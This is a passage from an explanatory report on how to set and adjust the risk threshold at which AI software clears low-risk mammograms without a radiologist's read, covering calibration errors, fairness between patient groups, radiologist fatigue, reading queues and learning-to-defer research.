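If we measure everything in reads, k = 1. Suppose that radiologists recall 1.2% of healthy women with low-scoring exams, about the rate in PRAIM, and that a false recall is as bad as losing 50 reads. Then fR = 0.6. Suppose also that missing a cancer is as bad as losing 5,000 reads, or 100 hours of a radiologist's time at 50 exams an hour, and that s = 0.8. The threshold is then 1.6 / 4,000.6, or 0.4 cancers per 1,000 exams. These values are illustrative, and the next table shows the effect of changing one of them.

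| Change | Threshold per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| A miss is twice as harmful (H = 10,000) | 0.20 |
| A miss is half as harmful (H = 2,500) | 0.80 |
| The radiologist catches 40% of cancers (s = 0.4) | 0.80 |
| Reading time is free (k = 0) | 0.15 |

As the last row shows, radiologists should leave the safest exams unread even if they have nothing else to do, because when the risk of cancer is low enough, the harm from false recalls outweighs the benefit of finding the rare cancer.

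The rule comes from medical testing, with a radiologist's read in place of the test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the same formula for the risk below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and trace it to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1980. Emergency medicine already uses it. According to *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, a trial protocol, patients with less than a 1.8% chance of a clot in the lung should not have the usual blood test. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* calculated a threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome. Both are around 50 times higher than 0.4 per 1,000. The threshold for lung clots is this high because a positive blood test leads to a CT scan, which does more harm than good in patients whose risk is below it.

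The threshold applies to the riskiest exam the AI clears, so the average risk among cleared exams will be lower. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) proves a result that, applied here, means clearing a group beats deferring everyone exactly when the group's average risk is below the threshold. In the invented round, the 6,000 cleared exams contain 0.17 cancers per 1,000, which is below the threshold of 0.4, so clearing them is better than reading all 10,000. But the riskiest few hundred of them might still be above the threshold, and the programme would then do better to clear fewer.

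The rule can also be checked against trials without knowing p or s separately, because s times p is the rate at which radiologists find cancer. In AITIC, two radiologists found 0.19 cancers per 1,000 mammograms that the AI had cleared. If finding one cancer is worth 5,000 reads, those finds were worth 950 reads but took 2,000, so clearing the mammograms was right. On tomosynthesis, they found 0.98 per 1,000, worth 4,900 reads. That exceeds the 2,000 reads plus roughly 600 for false recalls, so radiologists should have read those exams. If a tomosynthesis exam takes twice as long to read, though, the value of the finds nearly equals the work required.

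### Exams that are hard for both the AI and the radiologist

Halving the radiologist's sensitivity, s, doubles the threshold, because a radiologist who would probably miss the cancer adds little by reading the exam. On the exams that the AI would have cleared in Bernstein and colleagues' data, s was only 0.63, which raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.51 per 1,000. A programme that used the radiologists' overall sensitivity would therefore defer slightly too many exams.

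An uncomfortable consequence of this is that women whose tissue is hard to read would be cleared at a higher risk than other women. But the rule compares only two options, and a third, such as an ultrasound or MRI scan, may be better for these women. Pathologists do something similar when they order another stain for a slide they can't interpret.

A radiologist's sensitivity also changes over time. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most deferral methods treat the expert's reliability as fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases affect it. Their system estimates current reliability from the expert's recent right and wrong answers, and it made better deferral decisions than earlier methods on three tasks, one of them medical diagnosis. Screening programmes would struggle to do the same because they learn of missed cancers so late. If a tired radiologist's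 sensitivity drops to 0.6 late in the day, then under the rule, the model clears more exams, although reading them the next morning would usually be better.

### Who decides how bad a miss is?

H is the weakest part of the calculation. One way to estimate it is to infer it from what radiologists already do. Fan, Thompson and colleagues, mostly researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, did this in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023). As radiologists become more willing to recall women, they find more cancers, but each extra cancer comes with more false recalls. The point where they stop shows how many false recalls they will accept to find one more cancer. An earlier analysis of American data put this number at 162, and Fan and colleagues estimated 111 for European double reading.

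The illustrative values imply a ratio of 100, close to the European figure. Keeping R at 50 and using the American ratio would raise H to 8,100 and lower the threshold to 0.25 per 1,000. However, the method assumes that radiologists already strike the right balance. If American radiologists recall more women partly because they fear lawsuits, the American ratio partly reflects that fear.

Doctors' intuitive thresholds can be far higher than calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of how likely tuberculosis must be before a doctor should treat it without proof. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of the drugs gave about 2% to 3%, while doctors said 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors count harm they cause by treating a healthy person as worse than harm they allow by leaving a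 sick one untreated. In a small Rwandan study, adding costs and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the doctors' own 52.5%. In a larger South Asian study, adding them did not raise the threshold.

It is unclear which way this tendency would push a screening programme. When a radiologist overlooks a cancer, the error is an omission, but when software clears a woman who has cancer, the public may see the error as something the programme did to her.

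Patients disagree among themselves too. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a threshold as a statement of preference. A doctor who orders a prostate biopsy at a 10% risk of high-grade cancer is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A patient with young children might want a lower threshold, and one who dreads invasive procedures a higher one. Vickers and colleagues also note that a more effective treatment lowers the threshold. Cancers that would never have caused trouble raise it. If half of the cancers on low-scoring exams were like this, the average H would fall by at least half, and the threshold would double.

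The woman's interests also conflict with the programme's. She bears the harm of a miss or a false recall but doesn't pay for the read, so her threshold is the one with k = 0, or 0.15 per 1,000. Between 0.15 and 0.40 per 1,000, she would want a radiologist to look and the programme would refuse. That is rationing, and the usual defence of rationing applies only if the time saved helps another patient.

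Whether to use clearing at all can depend on the choice of H. Fan and colleagues reanalysed a Norwegian simulation on 122,969 mammograms, in which AI cleared the lowest-scoring 30%, 50% or 70% and two radiologists read the rest. Cancer detection fell from 6.1 per 1,000 women to 6.0, 5.8 and 5.3, and recalls fell from 32 per 1,000 to 26, 21 and 12. The next table compares the benefit and harm of each step, per 1,000 women, with R = 50. Radiologists had found the cancers counted as lost, so the losses already account for s.

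| Share cleared | Reads saved | False recalls avoided | Cancers lost | Net gain if H = 2,500 | If H = 5,000 | If H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0% to 30% | 600 | 5.9 | 0.1 | +645 | +395 | −105 |
| From 30% to 50% | 400 | 4.8 | 0.2 | +140 | −360 | −1,360 |
| From 50% to 70% | 400 | 8.5 | 0.5 | −425 | −1,675 | −4,175 |

Of the shares tested, the best is 50% if H is 2,500, 30% if it is 5,000, and none if it is 10,000. The published rates are rounded, so the 0.1 in the first row could be anything from almost 0 to 0.2, enough to change the sign of the middle result. Fan and colleagues found that expected utility, which they measured without counting reading time, fell by about 10% when the AI cleared 70% of exams. They suggested that this might be a small loss for so much less reading. But most of the fall comes from the last step, up to 70%, which loses more than it saves at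 all three values of H.

### Random errors

So far p has been the true risk, but the AI has only an estimate. Suppose the AI estimates a risk of 0.4 per 1,000 for each of 1,000 exams. Half of them really have a risk of 0.1 per 1,000 and the other half 0.7, and the AI can't tell which are which. The average is still 0.4, and both expected costs are linear in p, so only the average matters and the threshold doesn't change.

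The error still causes a large loss. An AI that could separate the two halves would clear the first and defer the second. Clearing an exam with a risk of 0.1 per 1,000 saves 1.6 reads and adds expected harm equivalent to 0.4 reads, for a net gain of 1.2. The blurred score forgoes that gain on 500 exams, a loss equivalent to 600 reads.

Random error also leaves fewer exams below the threshold. In the invented past round that illustrated CoDoC, the lowest band had 6,000 exams with 1 cancer, and the next had 3,500 exams with 14. If noise made 600 random exams from each band trade places, the lowest band would contain about 3.3 cancers, or 0.55 per 1,000 exams. That is above the threshold of 0.4 per 1,000, so the programme should no longer clear the whole band. It would have to find a safer part to clear and defer the rest.

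All this assumes that the AI states the new average correctly. If it still reports 0.17 per 1,000 for the lowest band, random noise has made it consistently understate risk at the bottom of the scale. This happens easily, because the lowest-scoring exams include some that scored low by chance.

### Systematic errors

If the AI's risk estimates are consistently a third of the true risk, an exam with an estimated risk of 0.4 per 1,000 has a true risk of 1.2 per 1,000. Clearing it saves 1.6 reads but causes expected harm equivalent to 4.8 reads. To clear only exams with a true risk below 0.4 per 1,000, the programme has to lower the threshold for estimated risk to 0.4/3, or about 0.13 per 1,000.

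Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, give a general way to adjust the threshold for a miscalibrated model. They find the score at which the observed risk equals the threshold for true risk, and use that score as the cutoff. This works whenever observed risk always rises with the score. Measures of ranking don't detect miscalibration. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of high-grade cancer is told that it is 4% and declines a biopsy.

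Threefold errors are plausible, at least for general-purpose models. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested eight models on glioma patients' brain scans. Each model was wrong on at least 54% of its "no" answers, yet Gemma-4-12B, for example, was about 90% confident in its "no" answers.

Usually nobody knows the size of the error in advance. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the stated risks are right and a 10% chance that they are ten times too low. On average, the true risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the stated one. The threshold should therefore fall by almost half, from 0.4 per 1,000 to 0.4/1.9, or about 0.21 per 1,000, even though the stated risks are probably right.

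A chance of equally large errors in the other direction barely changes the threshold. If there is also a 10% chance that the AI's risk estimates are ten times too high, the average factor is 0.8 + 1 + 0.01 = 1.81, giving a threshold of 0.22. Overstating risk wastes some reads, but understating it by the same factor causes the programme to miss many more cancers. Uncertainty about calibration is therefore a reason to defer more until the site has measured the error on its own patients.

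### Planning for the worst case

The 10% in that example is a guess. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, avoid such guesses by assuming only a limit, α, on how far the stated risk can be from the true risk at any score. They choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight.

Let t be the threshold for true risk, here 0.4 per 1,000. If α is below t, the threshold doesn't change. If α is between t and 2t, the threshold falls to 2t − α. If α is 2t or more, the AI should clear nothing.

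To see why, suppose α is 0.6 per 1,000, the original threshold is 0.4, and an exam has a stated risk of 0.3. Its true risk could be as high as 0.9, so clearing it could be wrong by as much as 0.5. Its true risk can't be below zero, so deferring it can be wrong by at most 0.4. Deferring is therefore safer. At a stated risk of 0.2, either choice could be wrong by up to 0.4, so 0.2 becomes the new threshold.

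This is extremely strict for screening, because few programmes could rule out an error of 0.8 per 1,000, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Most would therefore never clear an exam. Rothblum and Yona saw a milder version of the problem in 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, where thresholds based on the largest calibration error often made decisions worse. They did better with a limit on the average error, but at thresholds as low as 0.4 per 1,000 that limit is even stricter, and it clears practically no exams once the average error could exceed that same figure.

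The worst-case rule makes sense for a new system that nobody has tested locally. Local testing gives a programme some evidence about which errors are likely. If the programme keeps the worst-case rule despite that evidence, it gives up time savings to guard against faults the system probably doesn't have.

### One fault, thousands of patients

Radiologists mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas a fault in an AI affects every exam it scores. Suppose that a large programme clears 600,000 exams a year and normally misses 100 cancers among them. With a 10% chance of a fault that multiplies misses by ten, the expected number is 190, but in any given year the programme will miss either about 100 or about 1,000. Several countries could have a bad year at the same time, because they buy from the same few companies. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review by Sossavi,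 Roy and Molière (2026), three products accounted for seven of twelve studies.

The clearing rule gives 1,000 misses at once the same weight as 1,000 spread over ten years. A programme could reasonably give the sudden misses more weight, because after a scandal women might stop attending, and hospitals would have to reread hundreds of thousands of images while treating the women they had missed. If each miss in the faulty case counts double, the average factor becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2.9, and the threshold falls from 0.21 to 0.14 per 1,000.

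The counterargument is that a missed cancer is just as bad for the woman whether or not a thousand other women have one. Reads used to avoid a cluster of misses can't be used to prevent scattered ones, and if the scattered ones are more numerous, more women are harmed overall. A shared fault is also easier to correct, because the programme can rerun corrected software on the stored images but has no similar way to find the errors of one tired radiologist. So the extra weight on clustered misses should probably cover only consequences beyond the individual patients, such as lost trust, and it should be much smaller for a programme that would notice a fault within weeks than for one that would take years.

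### Different thresholds for different patients

Pfohl and colleagues show that a single score threshold is best for everyone if the model is calibrated in each group and the harms are the same. When calibration differs between groups, the same score threshold corresponds to different levels of actual risk. In the earlier example of uneven failure, the women the AI cleared had a cancer risk of 1 per 1,000 if they had very dense breasts and 0.07 per 1,000 otherwise. The first figure is above 0.4 per 1,000, so radiologists should read at least some of the dense exams that the AI is clearing. Lowering the score threshold for women with very dense breasts would give them the same threshold on actual risk as everyone else.

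That conclusion depends on s, which is likely to be lower in dense breasts. If s is 0.4, the threshold is 0.8 per 1,000, and reading all of these exams is still better than clearing them all. If s is 0.3, the threshold rises to 1.07 per 1,000 and clearing them all becomes better, although another kind of scan may be better than either.

Leaving the patient's group out of the calculation does not make it fairer. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives an example from diabetes screening, where risk differs between ethnic groups. Without race and ethnicity in the model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would go unscreened although they could expect to benefit, and about 9% of white patients would be screened although the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits for them.

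Overall results can hide harm to particular groups of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain when it is unsure usually raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. The problem was smaller for models that were equally accurate across groups before they abstained. In Rothblum and Yona's data on brain injuries, the model was much less well calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen. At some thresholds, using the model for these patients was worse than not using it, but a more cautious threshold removed that harm.

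Pfohl and colleagues found that, when predicting heart disease, training a model to equalise error rates typically gave no group a better result than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. But they assumed that outcomes are recorded equally well in every group and that capacity is unlimited, and screening meets neither condition. If radiologists and AI both miss more cancers in dense breasts, the records will understate the risk for patients who have them, at least until the cancers cause symptoms.

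When there are too few radiologists to read every exam above the best threshold, a programme also has to decide which patients go without a radiologist's reading. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) describes two options. The programme can raise the threshold in whatever way preserves the most total benefit, or keep it closer to the ideal for the group that benefits least. The second option usually reduces total benefit. The paper recommends plotting the combinations for which neither goal can improve without hurting the other, which at least shows how much total benefit would be lost by distributing it more fairly.

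### Fixed limits on missed disease

Many people would rather not assign a value to a missed cancer, and most studies of clearing avoid doing so explicitly. Sossavi and colleagues list how the studies in their review chose their thresholds. Some used the manufacturer's default, and one aimed to exclude about half of the exams. An American study chose the cut-off that would have kept every cancer radiologists had found in its validation data. Fan and colleagues report that, on new exams, this rule cleared 19.3% of mammograms and missed about one additional cancer, lowering sensitivity from 90.6% to 90.1%. Allowing no additional misses in the validation data therefore did not guarantee that there would be none on new exams, and it left most of the possible time savings unused.

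The public can understand a fixed limit, and an auditor can check it without an opinion about H. It can also match a standard that doctors already accept. The trial protocol on lung clots justifies its rule partly in this way. Clots occurred in 1.4% of the patients the rule cleared, and doctors already tolerate up to 3% after a negative scan of the arteries.

However, a limit on the average miss rate can permit bad decisions. Suppose a programme allows at most 0.4 missed cancers per 1,000 cleared exams. The 6,000 exams cleared in the invented round contain only one cancer, so the programme could clear another 1,000 exams containing 1.8 cancers and just meet the limit, with 2.8 cancers in 7,000. But those extra exams have more than four times the break-even risk. Clearing them would save 1,600 reads but do harm equivalent to about 7,200 reads. The limit permits this because the thousands of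 very safe exams lower the average. A limit on the risk of the exams closest to the threshold would prevent it, but takes far more data to check.

A threshold also implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, whether or not anyone has chosen it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* notes that sending a cell sample to an expert at a 5% risk of cancer treats a miss as about 19 times worse than an unnecessary review. This is much less cautious than the screening example, where the equivalent ratio is about 2,500. Another study in Sossavi and colleagues' review chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. At a prevalence of 0.6%, giving the two equal weight treats one missed cancer as equal to 166 false alarms, which happens to be close to the American estimate of 162.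 At a prevalence of 10%, the ratio would be only nine.

A programme can use both approaches, setting the threshold by weighing the harm of a missed cancer against the reading time saved, and adding a limit on missed cancers in case its values for H or s are badly wrong. If the limit is stricter, the programme can calculate how much reading time it implies a missed cancer is worth. For example, refusing to clear any exam with a risk above 0.1 per 1,000 means valuing a missed cancer at about 20,000 reads, or 400 hours of a radiologist's time.

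## How should the threshold depend on clinicians' workload?

The clearing rule set the price of a read, k, at 1, which assumes a programme can always buy one more read at the usual price. In the short run it usually can't. A screening unit has a fixed number of radiologists in a given week, and if the AI defers more exams than they have time for, some exams wait or the radiologists hurry. So k depends on how busy the radiologists are.

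### A fixed number of reads

Suppose the radiologists have time for only 3,000 of the 4,000 exams that the AI defers in the invented round. The sensible choice is to leave the 1,000 lowest-risk exams unread, even though all of them would have been worth reading at the usual price. Reading any one exam now means giving up another that was also worth reading, so the true price of a read is the value of reading the best exam left unread. Economists call this a shadow price because nobody pays it, but decisions should still take it into account.

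In symbols, let p* be the risk of the last exam that fits. Setting the threshold at p* and solving the clearing rule for k gives

k = p*(sH + fR) − fR

The next table uses the earlier values (H = 5,000, s = 0.8, fR = 0.6) and plausible risks for the last exam read. One unit is the usual value of a read.

| Reads available | Risk of the last exam read, per 1,000 | Price of a read |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
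| 4,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 6,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

While capacity is the limit, the programme doesn't have to agree on how bad a missed cancer is. If radiologists are equally good at all the exams, they should read the riskiest 3,000 whether H is 2,500 or 10,000. H matters when the programme decides whether to pay for more capacity.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a similar result for any number of readers, human or AI, when each must take a fixed share of the cases. The best policy gives case x to the reader a with the highest value of

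μ_a(x) − λ_a

where μ_a(x) is the reader's chance of being right about the case and λ_a is the shadow price of that reader's time. Nobody knows the prices in advance, so the system keeps a tally for each reader that rises when the reader gets more than the planned share and falls when the reader gets less. The tally, multiplied by a constant, serves as the price. In their tests, this beat random assignment with the same shares. The human reader in one test was a single annotator whose stored labels for noisy photographs stood in for live answers. The method also learned the right answer immediately after every case, which a screening programme can't do.

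### When accuracy falls as the load rises

So far, an extra read has taken time without affecting the other reads. Suppose instead that every 100 extra reads lower the radiologists' sensitivity by 0.1 percentage points. With 59 cancers in the reading pile, radiologists would miss an additional 0.059 cancers per 100 extra reads, or 0.00059 per read. At 5,000 units per missed cancer, this adds 2.95 units to the loss counted for each read, raising it from 1 to 3.95. The threshold then rises from 0.4 per 1,000 to 4.55/4,000.6, or about 1.1 per 1,000.

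Deferring more exams can then cause more misses. Reading an exam with cancer risk p finds 0.8p cancers on average but adds 0.00059 misses among the other exams. Below a risk of about 0.74 per 1,000, reading the exam causes more misses than it prevents, even before counting the radiologist's time. If the radiologists also read all 6,000 cleared exams, their sensitivity would fall by 6 points, and they would miss about 3.5 more of the 59 cancers in the other exams while looking for one cancer in the cleared exams.

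The slope is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. With a slope one tenth as steep, the price would be about 1.3 and the threshold 0.47.

### Measured effects of long reading sessions

In Norway's screening programme, radiologists' sensitivity fell as they read more exams in one sitting (a run of readings without a break of 15 minutes or more). *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. After adjustment for time of day and weekday, sensitivity was 88.6% at the 10th exam of a sitting, 86.9% at the 100th and 84.8% at the 200th. Specificity rose from 94.8% to 96.2% between the 10th and 200th exams, so radiologists were becoming less inclined to call anything suspicious.

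Sensitivity in the Norwegian data fell by about 0.02 points per exam, which is numerically much steeper than the assumed 0.1 points per 100 reads, but the fall is by position within one sitting, so an extra exam affects only the exams that follow it in that sitting. A sitting of 100 exams from the invented reading pile would contain about 1.5 cancers, and on average half of them would come after the extra exam. The extra exam would therefore cause about 0.00015 more missed cancers, a loss of 0.74 units. That would bring the total burden of an extra exam to 1.74 units and the threshold to 0.58 per 1,000. The loss from missed cancers would reach the assumed 2.95 units only in sittings of 400 exams. Fewer false alarms would offset at most a quarter of that loss, even if every false alarm in the data had led to a recall.

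The Norwegian estimate of the decline could be too low or too high. It left out interval cancers, so it counted a miss only when the other radiologist had caught the cancer. The first three exams in a sitting also contained far more cancers than later ones, apparently because colleagues had pointed out suspicious exams. Backmann and colleagues dropped those three from the adjusted analysis, but if radiologists still tended to read obvious cancers early, the estimate would overstate the decline.

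An English study reached the opposite conclusion. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 readers who examined mammograms from 1.07 million women, and counted cancers that appeared up to three years later. They report that detection did not fall over 200 consecutive exams, while individual readers' recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per exam fell from 74 to 55 seconds. They argue against limits on session length.

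The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because both results are compatible with a small decline in detection. In the English study, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer are multiplied by 0.998 for every five exams. Over 100 exams, this compounds to a fall of about 4% (95% confidence interval from a fall of 11% to a rise of just under 2%). In Norway, the detection rate fell by about 5% between the 10th exam and the 100th.

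English readers also chose their own pace and breaks, so many may have stopped when they felt tired. A deferral system that keeps adding exams to a fixed shift would take away that choice, and neither study measured the effect of losing it.

Results on shift work in general radiology are mixed. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a 2025 review, reports that errors occurred on average nearly nine hours into a shift. It also gives major discrepancy rates for MRI and CT angiography of 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, suggest reading advanced scans during the day where possible. But *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference between shifts in errors on 1,006 X-rays.

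A hospital's schedule may affect radiologists' accuracy more than the time of day does. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports slightly fewer corrections to emergency reports at night than by day, though chance could explain the difference. The radiologists in the study read about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, and their hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift.

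### Rules that track fatigue

If clinicians' accuracy does fall during a shift, a system could defer fewer cases to them as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called FALCON. It assumes that an expert's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve as cases accumulate. The system learns by trial and error when to use the expert, within limits on the expert's total workload. It has to plan ahead because deferring a case now makes the expert less accurate on later ones.

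At every coverage level, FALCON was more accurate than methods that treat the expert's performance as constant, and the gain was larger when the simulated expert tired quickly. On a set of everyday photographs, its accuracy averaged over all coverage levels was 72.4% with rapid fatigue, compared with 67.4% for the best alternative. With an expert who stayed alert, the figures were 79.6% and 78.8%.

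All the experts were simulated. One test on images of colon tissue used a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That decline is about six times as steep as the decline in Norway. The model also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that experts don't recover within a session. For screening radiologists, the gain would probably be closer to the gain for simulated experts who didn't tire.

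Mou and Wynn's system tracks changes in an expert's reliability. They based their chest X-ray test on a study of how radiology residents' performance declined over the working week, and amplified the decline to make differences between methods easier to see. The area under the ROC curve was 0.792 with ordinary learning to defer and 0.836 with their system. A simpler version that used the time in the working day, but not the expert's recent answers, reached 0.837.

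That is encouraging for screening, where feedback comes too late, because a programme could instead use a timetable of typical performance. In tests on photographs, withholding all feedback about the expert lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points when the expert followed the usual pattern, though feedback helped more when the expert performed unusually badly for a while. Mou and Wynn warn that an employer could use records of experts' performance to monitor individual workers. They add that a model that takes over from tired experts reduces human oversight, and they recommend letting the expert override it.

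Clinicians' availability can change as well as their accuracy, for example when a shift ends. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) prove in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* that, under certain assumptions, a system can learn to choose well from a changing group even if it finds out only whether the chosen model or expert was right. They tested their method on synthetic and benchmark data.

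### Queues

Radiologists may have enough capacity over a year and still fall behind in a particular month. A deferred exam then joins a queue and delays the exams that join behind it before the queue next empties.

Suppose the radiologists read 400 exams a day, the AI defers 380 a day to them, and 2,000 are waiting. The queue shrinks by 20 exams a day, so it takes 100 days to clear. Deferring one more exam makes the queue one exam longer until it clears, which adds 100 days of waiting in total, spread over thousands of women. With 200 exams waiting, the queue clears in 10 days and the extra exam adds 10 days of waiting.

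One way to estimate the harm of waiting is to treat a missed cancer as a cancer found two years late, at the next screen. If the harm grows steadily over the two years, each day of delay for a woman with cancer does 5,000/730, or about 7, units of harm. About 1.5% of the women in the reading pile have cancer, so a day's delay does an average of about 0.1 units of harm per exam. Including the delay it causes, a read then counts for about 2 units with 200 exams waiting and 11 with 2,000. The threshold is 0.65 per 1,000 with the shorter queue and 2.9 per 1,000 with the longer one. These figures are probably too high for breast screening, where a delay of a few days should do very little harm.

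A fixed threshold does not change with the length of the queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social media platforms, where software decides which posts need human review. Its rule sends a post to a reviewer if the expected harm this would avoid, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting, so the queue length acts as the shadow price.

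They measure each rule's average extra loss compared with an ideal that has the same reviewing capacity. For rules that send reviewers either every post or none, this loss grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay in circulation. For their rule, it grows only with the square root of that time. In their simulations, their rule also did better than rules that ignore the queue. They assume that reviewers are always right.

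Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the best rule for a language model backed by experts. Let h be the model's chance of being right at a given level of confidence, c the cost of a wrong answer, and M(b) the full cost of one more deferral when b questions are waiting. M(b) includes the expert's time and the extra waiting for later questions. The system should defer when

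c(1 − h) > M(b)

In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert's review, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. The experts completed a review in 35% of rounds. With those values, the system should never defer an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, and the cut-off falls as the queue grows.

The system learns h only from deferred questions, so if it becomes too confident too early, it stops deferring and no longer gets the data it needs to correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore start from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. Lykouris and Weng address the same problem by sending some posts to reviewers mainly so that the software can learn from them, and they keep at most one such post in the queue at a time.

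The medical test used exam questions and small Qwen models, whose confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. A rule that treated the confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning version. The experts in this test were simulated and always right. None of the papers on workload, queues or fatigue tested its rule on clinicians at work.

Reading the most urgent cases first may help more in medicine than changing the threshold, but neither queueing rule is designed to do this. If radiologists read the highest-scoring exams first, a borderline exam delays only other borderline exams. At a risk of 0.5 per 1,000, a day's delay causes about 0.003 units of harm instead of 0.1, so even 100 added days of waiting cause only about 0.3 units. The programme would need a maximum wait so that low-scoring exams didn't go unread for months. In emergency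 radiology, where an hour can matter, the penalty for deferring an exam should rise much faster with the backlog.

### A pile with fewer easy cases

Clearing reduces the number of exams radiologists read. It also raises the share of cancers among the exams they do read, which may make them less likely to miss cancers. Backmann and colleagues think that long runs of healthy exams may partly explain the decline within a sitting. If so, clearing could make the decline smaller.

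But the same decline leads to more missed cancers in a filtered list, because a larger share of the exams contain cancer. The Norwegian radiologists read exams with just under 5 known cancers per 1,000, about a third of the rate in the invented pile. Filtering would have to make the decline about two thirds less steep just to keep the number of cancers missed per extra exam the same.

Filtered lists may also be more tiring. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six experiments in which the sets of images contained extra disease. According to Backmann and colleagues' summary, sensitivity fell and specificity rose over sets of 60 to 100 bone X-rays, chest X-rays or chest CT scans, but not over 27 to 50 mammograms. So a higher share of disease doesn't always prevent sensitivity from falling. *Radiologist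 burnout*, a 2026 article, adds that reading many normal exams helps radiologists recalibrate and remember normal anatomy, and that teaching also depends on normal exams.

The share of reading time saved is also smaller than the share of exams cleared. If a plainly normal mammogram takes 20 seconds to read and any other takes 60, clearing the 60% of exams that are plainly normal removes only a third of the reading time. A borderline exam is probably one of the quicker ones left, so the threshold should be based on the time it takes to read that exam, which may be well below the average.

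### Busy days and quiet days

Suppose a woman's exam has a cancer risk of 0.8 per 1,000. On a quiet day, with the threshold at 0.4, a radiologist reads it. On a busy day, with the threshold at 1.1, the AI clears it. Her chance of leaving with an undetected cancer is 0.16 per 1,000 on the quiet day and 0.8 on the busy one, five times as high. She had no say in the unit's workload, and nobody will tell her that it affected how her exam was read. Many people would object that a patient's safety shouldn't depend on how busy the unit is.

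A fixed threshold also adds risk on busy days, because it sends the extra exams to radiologists who may be tired or behind. That risk falls on every woman whose exam they read, including those most likely to have cancer. Moving the threshold instead puts the added risk on women whose risk is low to begin with. This is a reasonable defence of moving it if radiologists' accuracy falls with workload, but a much weaker one if the English conclusion is right.

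In screening, daily differences in the threshold are mostly unnecessary. If radiologists read Monday's exams down to a risk of 0.2 per 1,000 but stop at 1.0 on Friday, reading fewer of Monday's exams and more of Friday's would find more cancers with the same staff. A programme that pools its exams over a week or two can use one threshold for all of them, which is fairer and more efficient. Wu and colleagues found a modest gain of this kind when their system assigned cases in batches of 100 instead of one at a time, though batching added some delay.

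Emergency scans can't wait until radiologists are less busy. A hospital could set a safety floor for them, a level of risk above which the AI never clears a scan, however long the queue. The floor protects patients only if someone has time to read the scans. With the assumed slope in the screening example, making radiologists read exams with risks below 0.74 per 1,000 would cause more cancers to be missed than it would find. So a hospital that sets a floor also needs a way to bring in extra readers.

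The shadow price shows when extra readers are worth paying for. If a read is worth 3.95 units on busy days and an outside radiologist would charge 2, the programme should pay for outside reads before it raises the threshold. A price that stays high for months means that the programme is understaffed. Managers would notice this with a fixed threshold because the queue would grow, but a threshold that rises automatically keeps the queue short by clearing more women. The programme should therefore publish the threshold along with its waiting times.

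## How is a threshold set at a new site and kept right?

The clearing rule's threshold is a risk, such as 0.4 cancers per 1,000 exams. To find the corresponding score, each site has to run the software on its own past exams and count the cancers at each score. As with conformal guarantees, the result holds only if new exams resemble the old ones.

### Old thresholds, new exams

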